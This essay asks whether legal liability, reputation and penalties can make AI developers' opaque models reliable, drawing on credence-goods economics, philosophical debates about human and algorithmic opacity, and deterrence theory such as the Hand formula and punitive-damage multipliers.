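# Reliability without transparency: how consequences, reputation and legal liability discipline human providers, and whether they can discipline AI developers

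## Why people rely on services they cannot inspect

A patient usually has to choose a surgeon without being able to follow the surgeon's reasoning. She cannot interpret her own scans, and she is unconscious during the operation. Even if she recovers, she may never learn whether the surgeon operated well or whether she needed the operation at all. People depend on lawyers, pilots and car mechanics in a similar way.

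Services that people cannot inspect may work as well as they do partly because providers face consequences when they fail. An injured patient can sue a surgeon, a licensing board can end the surgeon's career, and news of bad work spreads. Nobody can fully see how an AI chatbot arrives at its answers either. Yet the public may already be asking general chatbots health questions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) points out, even though nobody promotes them for that purpose. The companies that build these systems also have money and reputations to lose. If consequences keep surgeons reliable, perhaps they can also push AI companies to make their systems reliable.

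A provider is any person or organisation that supplies a service others depend on. It is opaque if those people cannot check its actual reasons for acting. Its reliability is how regularly it does what they need, whatever the cause. A surgeon who is careful because she fears a lawsuit is therefore as reliable as one who is equally careful out of kindness.

Opacity is partly a matter of time. The Crooked Timber blog post *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), paraphrasing the philosopher Humphreys, describes a process as opaque when the person who must decide cannot survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time. A patient could in principle train as a surgeon for ten years and then check her own surgeon's reasoning, but by then the answer would be no use to her. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in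 this sense, though it is disputed whether AI systems are opaque in the same way.

### Credence goods

Economists call services like the surgeon's credence goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, adding a category to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them, and learns whether a wine is good by drinking it. With a credence good, the customer cannot judge the quality even after receiving it. More exactly, the customer can typically tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). The trouble arises because the same person diagnoses the problem and sells the cure.

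The outcome of a service can mislead customers about its quality. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily, who feels just as well as one who needed the operation. A bad outcome can mislead too. A wisdom tooth may start to ache even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

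A dishonest seller can exploit this ignorance by doing less than the problem requires (undertreatment), doing more than it requires (overtreatment), or billing for work he never did (overcharging). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons may operate less readily on people who can question them. But doctors' families may also be healthier or more eager to avoid surgery, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of overtreatment.

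### Three grounds for relying on someone

A patient might rely on a surgeon because she has inspected the surgeon's reasoning, knows the surgeon's record, or knows what the surgeon stands to lose. A provider can offer one of these grounds for reliance without the others.

Of the ways to judge a provider, inspecting the work is the hardest for a layperson. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments are of limited help because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that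 is some evidence of who knows more, though a practised debater can give the same impression. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, accepts that it is often rational to take an expert's word without examining the evidence, but argues that experts who hide their reasoning are harder to distinguish from people who merely sound like experts.

A track record lets patients rely on a surgeon whose patients survive without knowing why they survive. But the record is incomplete for credence goods, which are services whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after receiving them. A surgeon's record can include deaths and infections, which anyone can count, but will tend to omit operations that removed a healthy appendix. Credentials and the agreement of other experts fill some of the gap because they let patients rely on the judgment of people better placed to inspect the work.

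The remaining reason to rely on a provider is what the provider stands to lose. Goldman lists interests alongside biases, and they are often a reason for suspicion. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation, for example, has a motive to recommend operations. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite evidence that the frequency of caesarean deliveries rises with the difference in fees between caesarean and normal births. But a provider who responds to money in this way should also respond to the prospect of losing it, so penalties depend on the same self-interest that makes the surgeon suspect.

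Many philosophers would deny that relying on someone because of the consequences they face is trust. On the political theorist Russell Hardin's account, I trust you when your interest in maintaining our relationship gives you a reason to take my interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his reasons. The objection has force against Hardin's account but not against the argument from consequences, which claims only that providers will be reliable.

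### How a tort claim works

Lawsuits have the most definite structure of the consequences a provider may face. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most familiar tort is negligence, or causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists what the claimant must establish: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered injury or damage. For a surgical patient, duty is rarely in doubt. To prove breach, she must show that the surgeon fell below the standard set by the practice of the profession, and causation may be difficult to prove because she was already ill before the surgery. Under strict liability, she would not need to prove carelessness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part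 I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and in the United States it combines strict liability with an approach closer to negligence. A maker can be strictly liable for an item with a manufacturing fault. For design faults, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains, influential guidance for judges published in 1998 moved to weighing a design's risks against its utility, which is closer to negligence. A software fault looks more like a design fault than a manufacturing fault because it is usually in every copy.

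### The argument in four premises

The argument that consequences could make AI reliable is rarely set out in full. The reconstruction below combines claims that different writers make separately. "Developer" means the company that trains an AI model.

1. Many human providers are opaque yet reliable.
2. Much of that reliability comes from the consequences they face.
3. AI developers face such consequences, or law could make them.
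4. Pressure on developers makes their models reliable.

Therefore AI can become reliable without becoming transparent.

The opening premise holds for many providers, but it has many exceptions. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and fifty recommended treatment. In another experiment it reviews, more than half of the repairs mechanics made to an undercover customer's car were unnecessary. These dentists and mechanics were subject to some or all of licensing, liability and local reputation, yet they gave bad advice that customers could not easily detect. The premise is therefore safest where failure is obvious, as in a plane crash.

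Observing that surgeons who can be sued are careful cannot establish that consequences cause reliability. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this causal claim in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Buyers had either a serious or a minor problem and did not know which. Sellers posted prices for an expensive and a cheap treatment, learned the diagnosis of any buyer who chose to trade, and then decided what to provide and what to charge. With no rules in force, buyers and sellers realised 18% of the possible gains from trade, and sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. When the experimenters imposed liability, so that sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, the share of gains realised rose to 84%. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received left the share at 16%,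 not significantly different from having no rules, although theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also had little effect on the gains realised.

This is strong evidence that liability matters, but sellers in the experiment could not break the rule, so no buyer had to notice a bad treatment, find a lawyer, prove breach and collect the money. The jump from 18% to 84% therefore shows the effect of a perfectly enforced obligation, and the threat of legal action will presumably have a smaller one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a one-shot version of the game in which liability again raised efficiency among human players and visible treatment did not. It describes liability as the one institution that reliably sustains these markets, but notes that enforcement in real markets is imperfect.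 Consequences also don't explain all good treatment, since 27% of sellers in the 2011 experiment treated every buyer properly through all sixteen rounds with no rule requiring it.

The premise is only that the law could impose consequences on AI developers, so someone who thinks present law is too weak can still accept it. An analysis in Lawfare argues that developers already have considerable exposure to liability, because they owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* finds current US law inadequate, because it requires provable negligence and restricts punitive damages (damages beyond compensation, meant to punish or deter). In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence law to more of the harms that AI models cause.

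The step from developer to model has no close counterpart in the surgeon's case, because the surgeon who fears a lawsuit also performs the operation. With AI, the company has something to lose, but the model does the work. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, observes that the threat of professional discipline may bring a human adviser back to the standard but is unlikely to change an AI system's behaviour in the same way. Regulators might discipline the programmers instead. According to the article, this probably would not work well where a departure from the standard results from machine learning, because the programmers did not write the behaviour in question. So even strong evidence for the first two premises from surgeons and mechanics offers very little support for the step from developer to model.

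### Six conditions for consequences to work

A legal penalty changes what a provider does only under certain conditions. The list below is again a reconstruction, this time of those conditions.

1. The provider cares about the loss.
2. Somebody notices the failure.
3. Somebody traces the failure to the provider.
4. The penalty is large enough, and comes soon enough, to affect the decision.
5. The provider can pay it.
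6. The provider is able to change what it does.

A practising surgeon usually meets several of these conditions. She cares about her income and reputation, she may carry insurance, and she can change her technique or decline a case beyond her skill. The weak point is detection, because a patient who knows too little to inspect the surgeon's reasoning will also miss many of the surgeon's failures and so not report them.

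Economic theory offers a partial solution to this problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability rules out undertreatment directly, and competition then pushes sellers towards one price for every treatment. A mechanic who charges the same for a small repair as for a large one gains nothing by doing the large one needlessly, or by lying about which he did. The result depends on customers being alike and staying with whoever made the diagnosis. Chiu and Karni drop those assumptions but keep the rule that customers refuse to pay unless the service fixes the problem, and they prove that their market has no equilibrium without fraud. Penalties for visible failure do little to prevent fraud that customers cannot see. Under liability, the laboratory sellers still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could.

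A failure is harder to trace when several parties contribute to it. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, about a doctor supervising an AI system that is right twenty times in a row and then errs. The patient will sue the doctor. Even a prompt and large penalty may therefore fall on someone who did not build the system and cannot repair it.

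The size of a penalty, its promptness and the provider's ability to pay it are matters of degree, which formal models of deterrence handle by multiplying the chance of having to pay by the amount. But even a provider certain to face a ruinous penalty can respond only with the means it has. A surgeon who learns that too many of her patients get infections can change how she prepares for an operation. A developer that learns its model gives dangerous advice can retrain it, filter its answers or restrict its use, and then has to test whether the behaviour has changed. If none of these measures works, the developer can still withdraw the model.

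## Whether AI systems are opaque in the same way as people

Patients rely on surgeons whose minds they cannot inspect. Anyone who argues that it is therefore unfair to refuse AI systems the same latitude is assuming that they are opaque in the same way as people, or at least that the differences are harmless. Philosophers have debated this assumption mainly for algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole.

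### The double-standard argument

Much of the debate responds to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), who argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators risk demanding more transparency from algorithms than any person could provide. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions.

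1. People's decisions are opaque too, because the reasons they give often differ from what actually moved them.
2. We accept everyday reasons from people all the same.
3. AI systems can supply explanations of the same kind.
4. How much explanation we require should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever is deciding.

Therefore it is unjustified to demand deeper explanations from AI than from people making comparable decisions.

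Everyday reasons here are explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain a thing's behaviour: by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims, which he called the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends can understand her choice without knowing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms can be explained in a comparable way. A car insurer's model might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. This explanation omits nearly everything that happens inside the model, just as Mary's reasons omit nearly everything that happens in her brain.

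### How well people know their own reasons

The evidence that people misreport their reasons is uneven. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that lending decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on whether the lender likes the applicant. This is plausible, but it is only an opinion. They also cite a review of research on press coverage of trials, which concluded that the coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them try hard to be impartial. This is better evidence, because a judge swayed by a newspaper will not list it among her reasons. Zerilli and colleagues add that people can handle only three or four relationships between factors at once. That limits how well people reason, but they could reason badly and still report their reasoning accurately.

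Other defenders of the argument rely on a more direct experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

More recent work is more optimistic about people's self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process that a computational model inferred from the choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but participants were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample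 of decision scientists had predicted. *Transparency of AI Systems and Human Judgement* (Strahovnik, 2025) accepts that a double standard would need a justification, but finds the argument's view of human judgement too pessimistic. Choosing a home is very different from sentencing a criminal, so neither paper shows how well judges know their own reasons. It is still true that people are often wrong about themselves, but not as a general rule.

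### When everyday reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, deny that everyday reasons are always available from an AI system or always sufficient. They describe two kinds of situation that call for a higher standard, one of which is a malfunction. The Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people, had an automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle and relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design let a single faulty sensor bring the plane down, not just that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it.

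People malfunction too, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a neurological disorder can explain involuntary swearing better than a wish to insult can. But they see a practical difference, which is that engineers can often trace an algorithm's behaviour to its design and then change the design, while nobody can do much of either with a brain. Because people can shape algorithms as they like, they are also more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's. The right to privacy also protects people, but not machines, from some kinds of inspection.

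The other situation is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, a system whose workings nobody can translate into beliefs and desires. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, each representing the colour of a pixel. It might rely on the quantity x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, which corresponds to no ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs. Another program could produce a readable approximation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful. They conclude that we have to fall back on explanations of the design for such systems.

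The argument from malfunction is convincing where engineers can find the fault. The argument from proper black boxes is less convincing, because explaining the design of such a system may mean only stating its formula. That explanation would be accurate, but a rejected loan applicant could not use it.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the premise that people are as opaque as machines. When people give a reason, he argues, they often commit themselves to acting on it. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may be wrong about why she did so. But if she later ignores experience in another decision, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has a motive to act on the reason she gave. Through this process, which philosophers call mindshaping, a reason that did not explain her first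 decision can come to explain later ones.

When experimenters in the faces study later offered the same pair again, participants kept picking the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally chosen. In another study that Peters cites, participants rated a political statement, and experimenters then falsely told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many defended that view without noticing the error. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

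AI explanations often lack this effect. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending and a separate program that explains its predictions. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explainer may cite age when the predictor is using ethnicity. Giving that explanation doesn't make the predictor start using age, so the error lasts until a programmer finds it.

A chatbot is a harder case, because the same model writes both the answer and the explanation, and then generates later text partly from that explanation. This may make it more consistent within one conversation. But the explanation does not normally constrain the model in conversations with other people, whereas the recruiter's reason still constrains her when she assesses the next applicant. There is also little reason to think the explanation was accurate in the first place. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys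 opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and the model also seems to lack insight into its own workings.

Peters infers that people's stated reasons are mostly reliable from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This is weaker evidence for decisions about people such as patients and job applicants, who usually see only one decision and so could not notice an inconsistency. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI, and he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later behaviour. He also argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that scientists can rely on AI without transparency.

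### What people know of each other without inspection

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is already as transparent as people are. He argues that demanding more transparency from AI could still be justified, because what remains hidden in an AI system may be more dangerous. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill borrows Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no person would do on a hunch. He also argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an algorithm may find new ways to be racist and new ways to hide it. He would be equally unwilling to entrust decisions to new kinds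 of humans who varied as much and changed as fast.

Hill describes human opacity as safe, which is too generous, since people have done appalling things for reasons they kept hidden. His argument needs only the weaker claim that people tend to fail in familiar ways. A patient who has never met her surgeon still knows that the surgeon gets tired, wants to be paid, fears disgrace and doesn't want patients to die. The patient can therefore guess that the surgeon will be less careful at the end of a long shift and may be slow to admit a mistake.

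This shared background also helps people to question one another. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?* observes that we get by without inspecting each other's brains because we can ask for reasons and test responses. These methods work partly because the questioner is the same kind of creature and knows which answers should worry her. A model trained on human writing may resemble people in many respects but still make mistakes where a person would not, such as solving a hard problem and then failing at one that looks easier. We also can't assume that it has something to lose.

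On the other hand, people can test an algorithm in ways that no surgeon would tolerate. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), an applicant scores 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. A tester can change one fact about the applicant and see whether the score reaches the threshold. An algorithm may also treat identical cases identically, but *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) doubts that even a single judge does so. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try, however, and Hill is worried about the rest.

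Shared human nature is a limited ground for relying on other people. For example, an investment adviser who pays early clients out of later clients' deposits is motivated by ordinary greed. His record looks excellent because every client who has asked for money has received it. He gives sensible reasons and acts on them for years because this attracts larger deposits, and he abandons his commitments only when he would gain more by disappearing. His clients understand greed, but they cannot tell from his record or behavior that he is stealing from them.

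Their knowledge of greed does tell them what to check. They can ask whether the investments exist, and whether somebody other than the adviser holds the money. An auditor can catch him without learning anything about his mind. The auditor would have less idea what to check in an AI system with an equally good record, because the system could be unreliable without any motive to deceive. Its method might work on past cases but fail on new ones.

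### The trained expert as the right comparison

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that both sides have compared AI with ordinary people when they should have compared it with trained experts. We expect ordinary people to explain themselves in terms that most others can follow, but we don't expect this of an expert such as a structural engineer. On the philosopher John Hardwig's account, a layperson can reasonably defer to an expert when she has not done the inquiry herself, is not competent to do it and cannot assess the expert's evidence. Ross adapts these conditions to AI, suggesting that relying on an opaque model may be acceptable if nobody has performed the task at the same scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque one in the time available.

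Those conditions establish only that there is no better option. Laypeople still need credentials and agreement among independent experts to tell who is competent. Ross suggests building several models with different designs and training data and checking whether they reach the same decision. On this view, transparency is mainly a proxy for trustworthiness, which people could establish by other means.

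An engineer's reasoning is opaque to her clients but not to the other engineers who certify her, whereas a deep network may be opaque to everyone. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, hold that no human, however expert, can fully understand how a machine-learning algorithm turns inputs into outputs. They think testers could still establish that a medical model is reliable and fair by comparing enough of its recommendations with existing data. Certifiers could then examine results instead of reasoning, but doctors would lose a way to catch mistakes, including their own. A doctor who can see that a model recommended a treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity may realise that she overlooked a genetic risk or that the model made a mistake.

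Ross admits that AI also lacks the long history through which societies learned which credentials to trust. She tentatively proposes counting training epochs, the passes a model makes through its training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, since repeated passes through the same records add no new patients.

### Transparency between people

Sociologists have a different reply, which is that transparency is found between people rather than inside them. Rannisto and Turunen, in *We are all black boxes*, accept that people are largely strangers to themselves. But they treat transparency as a process in which somebody holds an agent responsible, the agent offers a justification, and others debate it. Turunen found this missing when a Finnish bank's automated system refused him a car loan. The employee he phoned for an explanation could only tell him that the machine made an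 overall assessment using data.

Zerilli and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They point out that courts restrict appeals, and that groups often accept worthless justifications. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added that she had to make copies, though this gave them no reason to let her go first. As Zerilli and colleagues concede, courts differ from queues. Opposing lawyers can question a witness under oath and compare her answers with documents, and a higher court can sometimes reverse the decision. None of this requires the witness to understand her own mind. An algorithm gives no testimony, so *Beyond Explanation* proposes that the people it affects should have a legal right to test it without access to its internals.

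### How much of the dispute is about accountability

Turunen's bank may have known why its system refused him and not told him. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that the debate has concentrated on technical opacity, although the black box is also a trade secret. A full account of the calculation would not have obliged the bank to reconsider. A right of appeal would have helped him even if nobody could interpret the system, because an employee could have judged the application afresh. Muralidharan and Savulescu therefore put more weight on whether people can justify and challenge a decision than on whether the algorithm is transparent. For loans and jobs, where somebody can review and reverse a decision, most of the dispute seems to be about accountability.

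Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that an algorithm cannot be fired, fined or imprisoned. They answer that penalties exist to counteract bad motives, so a machine without such motives does not need penalties. But penalties also make well-meaning people take more care, and the company selling the machine has a motive to release it before testing it properly.

But accountability does not fully answer Hill's objection, so opacity still matters to the argument from consequences. An appeal or a lawsuit starts only after someone has recognised a failure, and an AI system that fails in unfamiliar ways may do a lot of harm before anyone does. Legal pressure also does not help the engineer in Günther and Kasirzadeh's example, who has to understand the design to repair it.

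## How the prospect of paying for harm changes a provider's care

A hospital that may have to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them. How much it will spend on prevention depends on how likely it is to have to pay, how much it would owe, and what a patient has to prove.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to spend $40,000 a year on better monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. The monitoring would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the harm, would fall from $100,000 a year to $40,000. This $60,000 reduction is more than the monitoring costs, so patients and hospital taken together are better off if the hospital buys it. But the hospital itself saves money only if it would otherwise have had to pay more than $40,000 of that $60,000.

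### The expected penalty

The modern theory of deterrence began with crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the decision to break the law as an ordinary choice between costs and benefits, and meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. Suppose someone would gain Y from an offence, and has a probability p of receiving a punishment equivalent to losing f. The expected utility of the offence is

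EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values each outcome. On Becker's account, people commit an offence if this exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Raising either the probability or the size of the punishment makes the offence less attractive.

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the value of the offence simplifies to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) applies the same idea to lawsuits. A 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 is an expected liability of $10,000. A risk-neutral person would see that chance as equivalent to a certain bill for $10,000, while someone who dislikes risk would prefer the certain bill.

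If the hospital never had to pay for accidents, the monitoring would cost it $40,000 and save it nothing. If it had to pay for every accident, the monitoring would save it $60,000.

### The Hand formula

Courts that hear negligence claims need a way to decide how much care is enough. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) proposed one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had readjusted her mooring lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge owner's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame.

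Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if B < PL. Hand put no figures into the formula. He accepted that an attendant must go ashore at times, and held only that it was fair to require one on board during working hours in a busy wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

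Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the right comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected harm it prevents. For the hospital, B is $40,000 and the reduction in expected harm is 0.6% of $10 million, or $60,000. A court applying the formula would find the hospital negligent for operating without the monitoring. If the monitoring cost $70,000, the hospital could lawfully do without it, and an injured patient would bear her own loss.

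Not everyone defines reasonable care this way. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* contrasts the economic view with a Kantian one, in which the test is whether the risk to others is significant. Jurors may apply a third test. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), laypeople's judgments of whether behaviour was reasonable consistently depended on what other people did, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. If jurors judge hospitals this way, a hospital can skip the monitoring without being found negligent, as long as most other hospitals skip it too.

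Shavell thinks that courts weigh risk against burden roughly, mostly by a sense of fairness, and arrive at standards similar to those an explicit calculation would give. As evidence, he points out that courts demand more care when harm is more likely, larger or easier to prevent. Jaeger's results make this harder to believe of juries, though judges may still reason as Shavell describes.

### Care and activity

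Strict liability and negligence can lead the hospital to take the same care, because buying the monitoring is cheaper under either rule. Under strict liability, the hospital pays for every accident it causes. It expects to pay $100,000 a year without monitoring and $80,000 with it, of which $40,000 is for the equipment and $40,000 is for the accidents that still happen. Under negligence, it again expects to pay $100,000 without monitoring, but with monitoring it has taken due care and pays only the $40,000 for the equipment.

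But the hospital also decides how many operations to perform. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes care (the precautions someone takes while doing something risky) from activity (how much of it they do). Even careful drivers occasionally hit pedestrians, and they hit more of them the further they drive. Drivers who take due care pay for these accidents under strict liability but not under negligence, so only strict liability gives them a reason to consider the accidents before going for a drive on a whim.

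Suppose the hospital could open a second operating theatre with the same risks as the first. Patients would pay $60,000 a year more than the theatre costs to run, before counting monitoring or accidents. Under negligence, the hospital would spend $40,000 on monitoring, avoid liability for the remaining accidents, and make $20,000. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $40,000 for accidents, so it would expect to lose $20,000 and would not open the theatre. If the $60,000 measures everything that patients gain, the theatre is better left closed.

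This comparison assumes that patients don't know about the risk. Unlike pedestrians, who are strangers to the driver, patients are the hospital's customers and can refuse to pay. If they knew that they would bear $40,000 of expected harm, they would pay $40,000 less for operations in the second theatre, and the hospital would not open it under either rule. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule leads customers to buy the right amount only if they judge the risk correctly. Strict liability does so even if they misjudge it, because the price includes the cost of compensating them. Shavell makes an exception for losses that money cannot make good, such as death. The choice between the rules therefore matters more for a credence good than for a service whose risks customers understand.

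It also matters more when a lot of risk remains after reasonable precautions. A developer might test a chatbot with due care and still expect it to give some harmful advice, and the harm would grow with the number of users. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for that harm, so liability would not discourage it from releasing the chatbot more widely. Courts could partly compensate by requiring more care than the Hand formula does, which would make the activity more expensive. They could also use strict liability more often. According to Shavell (2018), they generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second requirement is a mistake. It is hard to see why a risky activity should escape strict liability because it is common.

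### When most victims never recover

The example so far assumes that every patient with a valid claim receives compensation. In practice, many victims receive nothing. Suppose that only one valid claim in five succeeds. Under strict liability, the monitoring then saves the hospital only a fifth of $60,000, or $12,000, in expected liability. It still costs $40,000, so the hospital skips it, even though it is as worthwhile as before for the patients and the hospital combined.

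Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose to correct this by increasing the damages in the cases that do succeed. Let H be the harm, D the damages and q the probability that the provider has to pay for a harm it is responsible for. The provider then expects to pay qD for each such harm. For this to equal the harm, we need

qD = H, so D = H × 1/q

The damages multiplier is therefore one divided by the probability that the hospital has to pay. If that probability is one in five, the court should award five times the harm, or $50 million, of which $10 million is compensation and $40 million is punitive damages. The monitoring cuts the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points, so it now saves the hospital 0.6% × 1/5 × $50 million in expected liability, which is $60,000 again.

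The table gives the hospital's total expected cost for a year in each case, including the cost of the monitoring.

| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Does the hospital buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every valid claim succeeds | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, every valid claim succeeds | $100,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, one valid claim in five succeeds | $20,000 | $48,000 | No |
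| Negligence, one valid claim in five succeeds | $20,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Strict liability, one in five, damages multiplied by five | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, one in five, damages multiplied by five | $100,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The negligence figures assume that a hospital without monitoring is liable for all its accidents, including those that would have happened even with monitoring. If courts could identify and exclude those accidents, monitoring would save the hospital $12,000 under negligence too when one claim in five succeeds.

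Polinsky and Shavell recommend that courts ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Otherwise, the damages can lead injurers to spend too much on precautions. In the example, if every victim recovered and courts still multiplied damages by five, the hospital would be willing to pay up to $300,000 for monitoring that prevents $60,000 of harm.

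American law generally uses a different test. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to face more liability, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to compensation. A hospital that skipped the monitoring to save money might well be neither malicious nor reckless. Calandrillo (2012) finds no justification for requiring malice or recklessness, and argues that courts should award punitive damages for ordinary carelessness when the defendant has escaped liability before.

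The multiplier is easy to derive but hard to apply, because a court has to estimate how often similar claims fail from a case that has succeeded. If the court wrongly believes that one claim in two succeeds, it will award $20 million instead of $50 million. Multiplying damages also does nothing to deter a hospital that could not pay $50 million.

Smaller awards may sometimes be enough. *Deterrence and Damages* argues that the full multiplier is almost never necessary, and the example supports this for negligence. On the table's assumptions, any award over $20 million would persuade the hospital to buy the monitoring, because buying it avoids liability altogether. But this depends on courts recognising due care.

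### What a court has to know

Under negligence, a court has to find out how much care the provider took and decide how much it should have taken. Shavell points out that the second task requires knowing what different precautions cost and how well they work. Under strict liability, the court does not have to judge care, so it can hold a provider liable without learning how the provider reasoned.

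Strict liability also encourages kinds of care that courts cannot see. In Shavell's example, a court may be able to establish how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver looked in the mirror. A negligence standard will therefore tend to leave out mirror checks, and the driver cannot avoid liability by making more of them. A strictly liable driver has to pay for the crash whatever caused it, so has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution. Similarly, a court can more easily check whether a hospital bought monitoring equipment than whether the anaesthetist was paying attention to it.

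Weil sees this as the main advantage of liability for AI. Regulators do not know which steps would make an advanced system safe, and he doubts they could match the expertise of the leading companies. Liability leaves the companies to find those steps or to delay a release until they do.

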